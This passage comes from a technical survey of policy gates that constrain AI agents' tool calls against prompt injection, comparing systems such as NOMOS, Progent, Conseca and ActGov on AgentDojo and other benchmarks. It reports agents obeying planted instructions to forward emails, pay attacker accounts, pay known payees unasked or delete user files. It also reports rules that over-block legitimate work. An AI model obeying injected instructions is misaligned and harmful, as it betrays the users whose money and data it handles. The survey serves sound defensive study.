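For the specific tools, $B$ is 58%. If the rules never block a clean run, at least 58% of the runs must contain a violation. If instead the only real violations are the ones that Hong and colleagues counted, in 23% of runs, and the rules catch all of these, they must also block 45% of the clean runs to reach 58%. We cannot tell these two cases apart from the block rate alone. A single rule that forbids all writes would score 100% in the middle column, but it would also prevent the agent from ever ordering a drug or recording a blood pressure.

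Judging from the printed rules, over-blocking seems to account for some of the total. One rule requires every service request that states a priority to be marked "stat", meaning immediate. Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed this rule from Hong and colleagues' server code, which was written for the benchmark's tasks, and it isn't in the policy. A second rule, which does come from the policy, forbids "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency. Together they block any request marked as routine. A check for contradictions would accept the pair, because an urgent request marked "stat" satisfies both. The first rule fired 280 times in the replay, and rules transcribed from the server code accounted for about a third of all denials.

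Another rule blocks every tool call after a tool returns an error. The policy tells the agent to stop and report errors, but if only a successful tool call resets the error flag, one mistyped date would block the agent for the rest of the session, much like the authentication deadlock. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, agents often read an error message and corrected their next call, which this rule would prevent. The rule may also explain some of the blocked runs that contained no write. The paper states that such runs cannot be blocked, but its totals contradict this.

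The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the user's confirmation before a write. An agent denied a write under these rules could then ask the user to confirm. A replay cannot show this because the recorded agent never receives the denial. A run would count as blocked even if the agent forgot to ask, was refused, asked, and then wrote the correct record.

Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that they measured coverage, not usefulness, and that developers tend to switch off a policy that is too strict. The experiment shows that the compiled rules apply to nearly every write. Testing whether they are the right rules would require running the agent with a user who can answer its questions, or asking clinicians to judge a sample of the denied calls.

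### What VeriGuard, FORGE and LEANGUARD prove

Other systems use heavier formal methods. In VeriGuard, described by Yu and colleagues, a model writes policy code and a verifier checks each function against a contract that states what must be true before and after the function runs. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the model tries again. This gives a stronger guarantee about the code than the checks in NOMOS do. However, the proof doesn't cover the run-time step in which another model translates the agent's data into the function's arguments.

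FORGE translates the policy into Datalog, a logic language for facts and rules. People review the result, and software checks whether it covers the original clauses and follows from them. A monitor then enforces the rules, but its guarantee depends on what it can observe of the application's state. FORGE raised the share of successful attempts from 58% to 98% on six selected airline and retail tasks, which are too few to show how it would perform on the rest.

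Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write their policies in Lean, a programming language in which one can also prove theorems. A model drafted the rules for τ²-bench and people corrected them, which gave 45 rules in about 580 lines. Rules can refer to the past, for example to require that the agent has looked up an order before changing it. The system decides on a call in context $c$ as follows:

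$$\text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p} p(c) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{r} r(c) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{f} \neg f(c) \;\land\; \text{no errors}$$

The program allows a tool call only if at least one permission $p$ applies, every requirement $r$ holds, no prohibition $f$ applies, and no rule fails for lack of data. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program allows a call exactly when the call and the history before it satisfy the policy's meaning in temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. Lean checks this proof once, when the developer builds the policy.

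In 1,390 conversations without the guard, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data. With the guard they made none, as the design guarantees. The count of 33 is low compared with the hundreds of violations in the NOMOS experiments, partly because Sankar and colleagues couldn't check from old recordings whether a customer had consented, and missing confirmation was the most common violation that Yu and colleagues found.

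### After a denial

If a gate reports only that a call did not run, the agent has to guess why. When Sankar and colleagues gave agents no reason, task success was 68.9%, down from 72.7% with no guard. When they gave agents the violated rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange", success was 70.9%, which is not significantly lower than with no guard. The number of blocked calls also fell from 983 to 719, because agents repeated themselves less. Agents still met the missing requirement and completed the action in only 9.1% of cases, compared with 5.5% without the hint. This rate is low partly because many of the denied actions were never permissible.

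LEANGUARD can also search for a corrected call and prove that the policy would allow it. If an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and asks to spend 70, the search can propose spending 40. Of 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, it found an allowed alternative for 88, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 of these, the alternative sent a refund to the original payment method.

The proof shows that the new call is allowed, but the customer may not want it. Someone who asked for a refund to a gift card may prefer to hear that this isn't possible than to get an alternative. The search requires each change to preserve the user's intent, but a developer has to define in advance which changes do. The search has run only on recorded denials, so nobody knows yet how agents or customers would respond to its proposals.

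LEANGUARD also shows why evaluations need to measure usefulness. Sankar and colleagues tested it on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, with a policy that let the agent read data but not write it. In travel, finance and legal work, the success rates of direct prompt injections and legitimate tasks both fell to zero. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely require a write, the agent still completed about 75% of them, and the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The telecom result is good evidence for the approach, but the attack figures for the other three domains provide very little.

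### When the rule is wrong

These proofs and checks concern only the rule as written, so if the rule misstates the requirement, a verified system enforces the misstatement without exception. Sankar and colleagues state that their proofs do not catch such errors. They also used a judge model to check conversations against the original policies. It flagged violations in 9.7% of conversations without the guard and 6.5% with the guard and its hints, although every call in the guarded conversations complied with the Lean rules. Some of these flags were the judge's mistakes. Others involved requirements that nobody had written in Lean, or confirmations that the simulated confirmation screen had recorded incorrectly.

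Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give a small example of how a verified monitor can miss a requirement. An agent must send the public part of a confidential report to Alice, once. The first policy lets the agent send only public data, only to Alice's address, and only once. It also lets the agent send Alice unrelated public text, which would use up the single permitted message. So they add a rule that the text must come from the program that removes confidential fields. An attacker can then have that program process a different document, and the policy allows the output. A further rule, that the program's input must be the report itself, closes this gap. Each version of the policy would pass a proof that the monitor enforces it correctly.

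Tests can find such errors if they don't repeat the misreading. One team that Yu and colleagues cite has a model generate examples of compliant and forbidden calls from each policy, and regenerates its checks until they pass on those examples. Because the examples may repeat the model's misunderstanding of a clause, the team also scored its checks on 61 tests written by hand. Such tests are more informative if the people writing them work from the threat or loss behind the rule. In the airline case, a tester who knew why basic-economy flights can't be modified would have reason to ask whether an upgrade on the same flight should count as a modification.

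## Policies generated for each task or revised from observed behaviour

A compiled gate applies the same rules whatever the user asks for. That works for an airline agent, whose tasks resemble one another, but a general assistant needs different permissions from one request to the next. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant with a `send_email` tool. The assistant needs the tool to email Alice an update, but not to summarise unread emails, when an instruction hidden in one email could make it use the tool to leak the rest. A fixed policy would have to either allow `send_email` during the summary, leaving that risk open, or block the update.

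*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an Android developer can usually settle an app's permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things, whereas nobody knows an agent's task until the user types it. Some researchers respond by having a language model write a new policy for each request. Others derive rules from records of what agents have done.

### Conseca's policy for each request

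*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a policy before the agent starts work. This policy model receives the user's request, the tool documentation, some example policies, and any context the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, an assistant for a Linux computer, the trusted context consists of the users' email addresses and email categories, the names of files and folders, the username, and the date and time. The policy model never receives email bodies or file contents.

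For each kind of tool call, the policy specifies whether the call is allowed, which patterns its arguments must match, and why. In one example, Alice asks the assistant to get her unread work emails and respond to any urgent ones. The resulting policy forbids `delete_email`. It allows `send_email` if the sender matches `alice`, the recipient matches `@work.com` and the subject contains "urgent". Ordinary code checks each proposed call against these patterns. If it blocks a call, the agent receives the written reason and can try something else.

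Even this short policy has mistakes. According to the written reason for its `send_email` rule, the recipient must be on the work email list, but the pattern accepts any address at work.com. It would also accept `eve@work.com.evil.net`, because the code searches for the pattern anywhere in the address. The policy would block a reply with the subject "Re: server down", however urgent. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to confirm that reasons and patterns match, and developers can have users approve each policy before it takes effect.

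Conseca keeps untrusted content from the policy writer because the enforcing code applies whatever policy it receives. If the writer read the inbox, an email asking for a copy of everything could mislead it into adding a permission to send one, and the code would then allow the attack. With the writer isolated, an email that misleads the agent still cannot change the policy.

The isolation depends on what the developer trusts. Tsai and Bagdasarian warn that an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction, and the same applies to file names, which their prototype trusts. The isolation also prevents the policy writer from predicting which tools the agent will need if the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email.

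Tsai and Bagdasarian tried 20 tasks of their own on an agent that used Gemini 1.5 Pro, with five trials of each.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Fixed, blocks every action that changes something | 0.0 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |

Conseca's security was tested with a planted email that asked the agent to forward messages about urgent vulnerabilities to an employee. Conseca's policies blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This shows that the idea can work, but one planted email is a very small test. The two fixed policies used for comparison are also extreme, and a sensible handwritten policy might well have beaten both.

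*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the design assumes the policy writer is safe. Enforcement is deterministic, but a model writes the policy, so the same request could get a different policy at another time.

### Progent's updates during a task

Progent also has a model write the first policy from the request and the list of tools, but the policy can change while the agent works. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum, a list of values or a text pattern. The rule also determines whether a refused call stops the agent, goes to the user for a decision, or returns an error message to the agent. Code applies the prohibitions first, then the permissions, and blocks any call that matches no rule.

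Conseca's writer fails on tasks like the paper's main example, in which a user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week".

| What the agent has learned | Change to the policy |
|---|---|
| Only the request | Allow a search for that email |
| The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Widen: also allow reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages |
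| The user's Slack name is `alice` | Narrow: allow Slack messages only to `alice` |
| One of the recent emails contains an injected request to forward the inbox to an outsider | None, if the model ignores the request or the approver refuses it |

A model proposes each change in two steps. It first decides whether the latest tool call could make an update necessary, without seeing the call's result, so that an attacker's text in that result can't influence the decision. If an update may be necessary, the model then reads the result and writes a new policy $P'$. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, compares this with the current policy $P$ by testing whether

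$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

where $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that $P$ allows. If the condition holds, the change is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, even if an attacker controls the model that proposes the changes.

This guarantee depends on the approver. In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver's answer had no effect on those results. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which alone cut attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%. Among the fully automatic settings, refusing every expansion was the most secure. Human review stopped every attack, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject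 a malicious address.

Only 6% of the proposed changes on AgentDojo were expansions. This is encouraging, but that figure doesn't measure how often a user would be interrupted during a task.

Organisations can add standing rules, which Shi and colleagues call generic policies. The code checks each call against these first and applies the task's policy only if no standing rule decides the call. A task's policy therefore can't restore a call that a standing rule forbids, but it may allow one that no standing rule covers. This means the combination can allow more than the standing rules do, contrary to Shi and colleagues' claim. An organisation should therefore write its limits as prohibitions. It should also use standing permissions sparingly, since a task's policy can't narrow them.

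### A bill with no recipient

One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is "Please pay the bill, like last month." *AutoDojo* (2026) classifies it as having an open parameter. The request names no account, so a model given only the request can allow `send_money` but cannot specify which recipient to permit. For a similar task in *IPIGuard* (2025), a plan written from the request leaves the recipient and the amount "unknown" until the agent has read the transaction history. That history also contains an injected message telling the agent to send as much money as possible to an attacker's account.

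Progent's solver can't tell whether a policy change favours an attacker. If the first policy allows payments to anyone, a misled model can propose a new policy that allows payments only to the attacker. The solver correctly classifies this as a narrowing, and Progent applies it without asking the user. If the first policy blocks all payments instead, adding any payee is an expansion, so Progent asks the user, who has to recognise the right account number.

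The bank could add a standing rule that the agent may pay only accounts the user has paid before. Code would build the list of allowed accounts from the recipient field of completed outgoing payments, so no text the model reads could add an account to it. A softer rule would let the agent pay a new account if the user confirms it.

| Payment the agent proposes | Any recipient | Earlier payees only | Earlier payees, others if the user confirms |
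|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's company, same account | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Attacker's account from the injected message | Allows | Blocks | Asks |
| Last month's company, which has changed banks | Allows | Blocks | Asks |
| New electricity company, named in a bill the user told the agent to read | Allows | Blocks | Asks |
| The user's landlord, for far too much money | Allows | Allows | Allows |

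The strict rule blocks the attack but also blocks two legitimate payments. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) includes a case like the electricity bill, in which the account number comes from a file the user named, and classifies the payment as one to allow. The softer rule leaves these cases to the user, which helps only if the user checks the account. A supposed change of bank details is also a common trick in invoice fraud.

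A tighter rule, based on the words "like last month", could allow payments only to accounts paid last month, up to the same amount. A winter heating bill might exceed that limit. The rule also wouldn't specify which of last month's payments was "the bill". The payment's subject line might show this, but a cautious developer would withhold subject lines from the policy writer, because the injected message in the *IPIGuard* example is in one.

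Sometimes the agent should ask the user what to do. In one run in *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), the agent opens a bill, recognises a planted message in it, finds no genuine payee, and asks the user whom to pay.

### ActGov's rules from traces and attacks

In the bill example, it matters where the account number came from, and the rules in *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) check this. A language model drafts the rules before deployment from tool specifications, which show what each tool can do; records of harmless tasks, which reveal rules that block too much; and records of successful attacks, which reveal missing rules. Its instructions allow it to use attack records only to tighten the policy.

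The rules refer to a fixed list of facts, each with a few possible values. Code computes some of these, such as whether a tool sends data out. A language model supplies others, such as whether an argument came from the user, a trusted document or injected content. Before deployment, a solver looks for a case that satisfies

$$\exists r, v:\;\; \mathrm{Domain}(r) \land P(r, v) \land \neg I(r, v)$$

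The solver searches for a possible combination of facts $r$ for which the rules $P$ give a decision $v$ that violates an invariant $I$, a security property stated in advance. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Zhang and colleagues deploy a set of rules only when the solver finds no violation of any invariant, and in their main experiments people also reviewed the rules.

The search covers only the stated invariants and assumes that the facts are correct, so their claim that a clean result guarantees the absence of exploitable loopholes is too strong. Suppose an invariant forbids payments to accounts that come from injected content. Even if the rules satisfy it in every case, the agent will still pay the attacker if the model labels the attacker's account number as part of the bill.

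The main test used AgentDyn, a benchmark whose legitimate tasks often require the agent to follow outside instructions or find its targets in outside content. GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds.

| Agent's model | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, ActGov | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed, ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% | 66.7% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
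| MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 60.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 43.3% | 11.1% | 0.7% |

On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ActGov, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell by 4 to 14 percentage points. These are good results, although few attacks succeeded even without the defence. In AgentDyn's 280 test cases, 10 to 31 attacks succeeded against each undefended agent, and one or two against each protected agent.

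The rules fit the benchmarks closely. One stops the agent from reading the bank balance before paying a bill unless the task requires it. Zhang and colleagues tested the rules on new pairings of tasks and attacks, but the scores for harmless tasks are consistent with a test on all 60 of AgentDyn's tasks, so the rules had probably been tuned on many of the same tasks. When they applied rules made for AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of harmless tasks. With AgentDyn's rules applied to AgentDojo, it completed 22%.

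The choice of drafting model also affects how many harmless tasks an agent completes. Without human review and with half the training data, three models each wrote rules that let through at most 0.7% of attacks. An agent completed 53% of harmless tasks under DeepSeek-v4-pro's rules and about 30% under each of the other two sets.

In the same tests, agents protected by Progent completed between 3% and 22% of AgentDyn's harmless tasks. The comparison favours ActGov, which had rules made for this benchmark. But the result is consistent with the example of the bill, because a policy derived mainly from the request will struggle when the request doesn't name the target.

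### AgentGuardian's rules from normal use

Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, learn rules from harmless runs alone. During a trial period, people use the agent normally and the system logs its tool calls. It records which tool followed which, and groups similar calls together. For each group, it derives text patterns for the arguments and numerical limits on properties such as length, time of day and processing time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 merges the draft patterns into a shorter list. The system then decides on a call with text $x$ and numerical properties $a$ as follows:

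$$\text{allow} \iff \text{order seen before} \;\land\; \bigvee_{k} \big(\mathrm{pattern}_k(x) \land \mathrm{limits}_k(a)\big)$$

The call must continue a sequence of tools that occurred in the trial, and it must fit at least one group $k$.

The sample policy, which covers a research agent's file-reading tool, shows how easily a learned pattern can be too wide. Abaev and colleagues say it limits the agent to text files in two folders, but the pattern has a third alternative that matches any path without spaces, so the agent may read practically any `.txt` file. The policy also allows reading only between 07:33 and 20:25, the range of times in the log, so it would block someone who works late.

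The rules were learned from 60 harmless requests for each of two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. In tests, they caught 18 of 20 misleading requests and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 harmless ones. They blocked six more harmless requests after the agent's model invented file names or chose irrelevant tools. Those blocks may have prevented errors, but the users didn't get what they asked for. With only 20 misleading requests, the true miss rate could be much higher than the observed 10%.

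With too little data, the system produced loose rules. Its pattern for the file-writing tool accepted any text when generated from ten examples, but was much narrower when generated from 60. More data doesn't necessarily narrow a rule, since the rule must also accept each new legitimate example. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns can't reliably separate harmless from malicious instructions in free text.

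### When tools, documents and threats change

Researchers have done little testing of how to maintain these rules. Shi and colleagues tested changes within a single task. Zhang and colleagues tested revising the rules before deployment, then froze them. Abaev and colleagues propose updating learned rules periodically, and Tsai and Bagdasarian propose learning from users' feedback, but neither team tested its proposal. None of the four teams changed a tool or a document after deployment and measured whether the rules adapted to the change.

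A new argument on an existing tool is more dangerous than a new tool, because a system that blocks by default will refuse a new tool until somebody writes a rule for it. In the calendar example, a rule that checks only the text passed to `update_event` would not cover a new argument for attendees. A developer could store the tool definitions used to write each rule and redraft the rule whenever a definition changes.

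Documents can change while the tools stay the same. In an example from *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a table from January 2025 lets an accounts-payable supervisor approve payments of up to 100,000, but a notice of 9 October lowers the limit to 50,000 from 15 October. On 19 October, the supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400 if it is within the limit. The benchmark uses this case to test agents, but a compiled rule could fail in the same way. A rule based on the table alone would allow the payment, and one updated on 9 October without a start date would refuse legitimate approvals until the 15th.

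A newly discovered attack should lead to a new rule and a new test case. After any change, the developer should rerun the harmless tasks as well as the earlier attacks. Progent's solver could help here, although nobody has tested it for this purpose. A change that only narrows what the policy allows still blocks everything blocked before, so its main risk is breaking legitimate work, while a change that expands what is allowed can also let an old attack back in. The model that revises the rules should not see all the tests, since it could write rules that fit only those cases. Shang and colleagues held back test scenarios for this reason when they trained their judge.

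Learning policies from observed behaviour gives an attacker another way to influence them. AgentGuardian assumes that nobody misuses the agent during the trial period, when an attacker could make a harmful action part of the normal pattern. Abaev and colleagues suggest dropping rare actions or having staff review them. But an attacker can repeat an action until it is no longer rare, and a frequency threshold may also remove a legitimate quarterly payment.

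A system that learns from its own decisions can reinforce its mistakes. In *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a judge model stores its past verdicts and consults them later. For actions whose danger depends on intent, storing every verdict raised accuracy by only two percentage points, and wrong verdicts could cause errors in later ones of the same kind. When Yang stored only verdicts on which two judges agreed, accuracy rose from 70% to 84%, and the share of stored verdicts that were correct rose from 70% to 97%. Yang tested this on prepared collections of actions, without live traffic or an attacker trying to fool both judges.

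Repeated patching can loosen a policy even if nobody tampers with it. Users complain as soon as the agent refuses a legitimate payment, but a missing prohibition draws no complaints until someone exploits it. Suppose the bank responds to complaints about new payees by allowing any account named in a bill. This fixes the electricity payment but also lets anyone who can plant a bill in the user's files receive money. ActGov's instructions address part of this risk by banning exceptions written for a single test case. The solver also rechecks the invariants after each revision, but patches can still remove any protection that nobody stated as an invariant.

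## Whether the constraints hold against an adversary

Ordinary users rarely try what a policy is supposed to forbid, but attackers do. If an attack on a constrained agent succeeds, the developer has to find out which step in translating the threat into a constraint went wrong, because each step needs a different fix.

| Failure | What went wrong | Example: an email assistant must not send customer records outside the company |
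|---|---|---|
| Ignored constraint | The model or judge did not apply the rule | The prompt states the rule, but the model emails the records to an outsider |
| Weak constraint | The system applied the rule, but the rule allows something that the requirement forbids | Code blocks emails to outside addresses, but the assistant shares the records through a public link |
| Missing threat | The system met the requirement, but the threat model left the attack out | An injected instruction makes the assistant delete the records, which no requirement forbids |

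If a model ignores a constraint when attacked, a more robust model or a check outside the model can fix the problem. If the constraint is too weak, somebody has to rewrite it, and if the threat model is missing a threat, somebody has to add it. A single attack success rate usually combines these three kinds of failure, and it leaves out any attack the benchmark's designers didn't think of.

### Ignored constraints

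*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition to make AI agents break their deployment policies, for example by disclosing protected data or making an illicit payment. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents built on frontier models, in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Attackers can try repeatedly, though, and when the organisers ran a selection of the attacks on 19 models, nearly all the agents broke their policy on most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more robust.

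Developers publish similar figures for their own models. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports results on a set of strong prompt injections from the security company Gray Swan. When the model used extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of 10 attempts succeeded in 33.6% of cases, and at least one of 100 in 63.0%. Newer models may well do better, and models already differ a lot. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues measured attack success rates of 39.9% for GPT-4o and 6.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, both without added defences.

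Defences that rely on a model have often failed once attackers knew about them. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, persistent attackers have consistently evaded published defences that mark outside text as data, and adaptive attacks have also defeated detectors of injected instructions. The trained judge model in AgentPolicyForge let through about 8% of attacks.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) audits three methods that are supposed to make models write secure code. SVEN adds a learned prefix to the model's input, SafeCoder trains the model further on secure code, and PromSec repeatedly rewrites the prompt until a scanner finds no more flaws. The audit changed the wording around each programming task, in ways a developer also might by accident, but kept the task the same.

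The share of programs that are both secure and working reportedly "collapses" to between 3% and 17% under attack. But the share was only 7% to 15.5% without an attack, and it rose under attack in two of the six comparisons. The attacks therefore don't explain most of the shortfall.

The published figures are also inconsistent with the measure's definition. The measure is supposed to count only programs that pass two static analysers, a review by GPT-4o and the unit tests, so it can't be larger than the share that passes the unit tests alone, but it is larger in all nine published comparisons. The unit tests check both function and security, so their results are a better guide.

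| Method | Secure and working, ordinary prompts | Secure and working, worse of two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| SafeCoder | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 13.3% | 3.1% |

By these figures, the attacks matter, especially for PromSec, but at least 86% of the outputs had failed before any attack. Static analysers often find nothing to flag in a broken program. Under one of the attacks, the analyser CodeQL rated 99.4% of PromSec's programs secure, although 71% of them didn't work.

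The audit is good evidence that a scanner's security score can't be trusted by itself, but it is weak evidence about current coding models because the methods ran on old ones such as CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### AgentDojo's banking tasks

AgentDojo allows a more direct comparison between constraints in the prompt and constraints on tool calls. Yu and colleagues tested several defences on its banking tasks with the same agent model, gemma-4-26B. They paired each of 16 user tasks with each of nine attacker goals and ran each pair twice, for 288 attacked runs per defence. They also ran each user task three times without an attack.

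| Defence | Attacks that succeed | User's task completed despite an attack | User's task completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Mark outside text as data | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Remove tools that the task should not need | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent, with generated policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
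| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The two defences that only change the prompt add little overhead, but the model still follows the attacker's instructions instead of the constraints in about a third of the runs. The other three restrict what the agent can do and stop far more attacks.

NOMOS, which compiles a written policy into a gate for tool calls, did not make the model any harder to fool. The agent still tried to make a call with the attacker's account or password in 122 of the 288 runs, compared with 142 runs without a defence, but the gate refused the call in all 122. If the agent had never tried to make such a call, zero successful attacks would have shown nothing about the gate.

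*Bounded Agents* (2026) removes the model's judgement from such a test. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserts the attacker's call, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. Any attack that succeeds therefore does so because the constraint allowed it, not because the model was fooled. Some of these attacks fail even without a defence, for example because the agent has not yet read the data that the attacker wants.

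Progent's 16 remaining failures came from weak constraints. Twelve occurred in two tasks that ask the agent to pay a bill without naming an account, and the other four in refund tasks where the agent has to find the recipient in the transaction history. As in the earlier bill example, the request gave Progent no account number to put into its policy. NOMOS refused all 37 attempts to pay the attacker in the same four tasks, because its rule allows payments only to accounts that the user named or had dealt with before. In one of the bill tasks, however, the legitimate account also appears only in the bill, so NOMOS refused that payment too and the agent could not complete the task.

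The comparison gives NOMOS an important advantage. AgentDojo has no written policy for the bank, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for NOMOS and revised it after looking at harmless runs. Progent received no such document, although its standing rules could have expressed the same limit on payees. The result is therefore better evidence about where a rule should come from than about which system enforces rules better. With only 16 tasks, the gap in completed tasks between the two systems (70.8% against 62.5%) could also be due to chance. The loss relative to no defence is statistically significant for Progent but not for NOMOS.

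Shi and colleagues report better results for Progent. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the attack success rate across all four AgentDojo suites fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining successes there involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think even a person could not tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. When they wrote rules by hand with that knowledge, no attack succeeded.

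### Money sent to the wrong payee

NOMOS scored 0.0% even though, in 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent responded to the injected message by paying somebody who already appeared in the account's history. The user hadn't asked for these payments, which came to \$710, but AgentDojo did not count them because the money never reached the attacker's account.

Yu and colleagues write that the policy permits these payments. Its sentence about payees does, but another sentence forbids any change that "nothing in the account holder's own turns asks for". The gate treats a payment as requested whenever the payee is known, so the constraint is weaker than the written policy. Closing the gap would require a rule that links each payment to a request for that particular payment, which Yu and colleagues have not tested.

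With another agent model, Llama-3.3-70B, the same thing happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the sums were much larger. The agent sent \$41,250 to known payees, including \$40,000 in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question. A bank would probably consider this a serious failure even though the attacker received nothing. If we count these payments as failures, the rates for NOMOS are 2.8% with gemma and 7.9% with Llama. The 5.6% for Progent counts only attacks that met AgentDojo's definition of success, so it isn't directly comparable with these adjusted rates.

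### The other three suites

The gate also stopped almost all attacks on AgentDojo's other suites, but its effect on legitimate work varied widely. The table gives the results for gemma. A malicious call "ran" if the gate let it through in a run that AgentDojo scored as a successful attack.

| Suite | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed, NOMOS | Malicious call ran, NOMOS | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, NOMOS |
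|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 0.7% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

An earlier set of rules for the Slack agent let 15 of 105 attacks through and allowed the agent to complete 57.1% of harmless tasks. Repairing one rule stopped all 15 attacks but cut task completion to 14.3%, a loss that few companies would accept. To stop injected instructions, the repaired rule allows only targets that the user named. This also blocks ordinary work, such as summarising an article that a colleague has posted and sending the summary to the team, because the agent has to act on links and names that it finds by reading.

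The table sorts what got past the constraints for both agent models. It includes harmful calls that AgentDojo did not score and two results that were not breaches, so the headline rate is not very informative.

| What happened under NOMOS | gemma | Llama | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: the agent paid a known payee on the attacker's orders | 8 of 288 | 11 of 140 | Weak constraint |
| Travel: the agent created a calendar event that the attacker wanted | 1 of 140 | 1 of 140 | Weak constraint |
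| Workspace: the agent deleted the user's emails or files on the attacker's orders | 0 of 560 | 9 of 560 | Weak constraint |
| Travel: the agent recommended something to the user that the attacker had chosen | 4 of 140 | 6 of 140 | Missing threat |
| Travel: the agent sent passport and card numbers to an address that the user had named for another purpose | 0 of 140 | 1 of 140 | Missing threat |
| Slack: the gate blocked every malicious call, but AgentDojo counted the attempts | 0 of 105 | 11 of 105 | None |
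| Workspace: the conversation became too long and AgentDojo counted a success | 0 of 560 | 2 of 560 | None |

In the calendar case, the policy required the account holder to have requested the event's title and participants, but the compiled rule only checked that the user had requested some change. The email deletions happened for the same reason.

A gate on tool calls can't block the recommendations, because the agent gives them to the user without making a tool call. The email with passport numbers also complied with the policy, which forbids sending such details only if the account holder didn't name the address. Nobody had considered that private data could be sent to an address that was legitimate for another purpose.

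### Attacks that the tests leave out

A benchmark can reveal a threat missing from a threat model only if the benchmark's designers thought of it. Kim and colleagues classify attackers by their access to the agent: an external attacker can only change material that the agent may read, a user-level attacker can write part of the agent's input, and an internal attacker can reach components such as the model or its memory. AgentDojo tests external attackers who plant instructions. Kim and colleagues also list other routes, including false data that contains no instruction, tools with malicious descriptions, and a poisoned memory. AgentDojo does not measure resistance to most of these, so an agent with a perfect score may still be vulnerable to them.

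Shi and colleagues deliberately excluded two attacker goals from the travel suite, so Progent's 1.0% doesn't cover them. In both, the attacker tries to steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They argue that someone who controls the hotel information could falsify it without an injection, and that even a person wouldn't notice. The exclusion is reasonable for a system that checks tool calls, but a travel company might still care a great deal about whether outsiders can influence its recommendations.

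The payee rule in NOMOS trusts the account's transaction history. AgentDojo's attackers can change the text of existing entries but cannot create new ones. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker who could add an entry would become a known payee, a threat their results don't measure. They recommend that companies treat any rule that relies on such records as part of the attack surface and require, for example, that the user has previously sent money to the payee.

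The same failure can count as a weak constraint or a missing threat, depending on how broadly the requirement is written. The Hugging Face incident, for example, is a missing threat if the threat model lists OpenAI's agents as trusted and a weak constraint if it doesn't.

### What a low rate or a zero can show

With enough attempts, an adversary is likely to get past any constraint or judge that sometimes fails. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. An agent that resists 99% of emails containing injected instructions could therefore still be more likely than not to fail within the first hundred. If the agent can move money or delete files, a single failure may be enough to cause serious harm.

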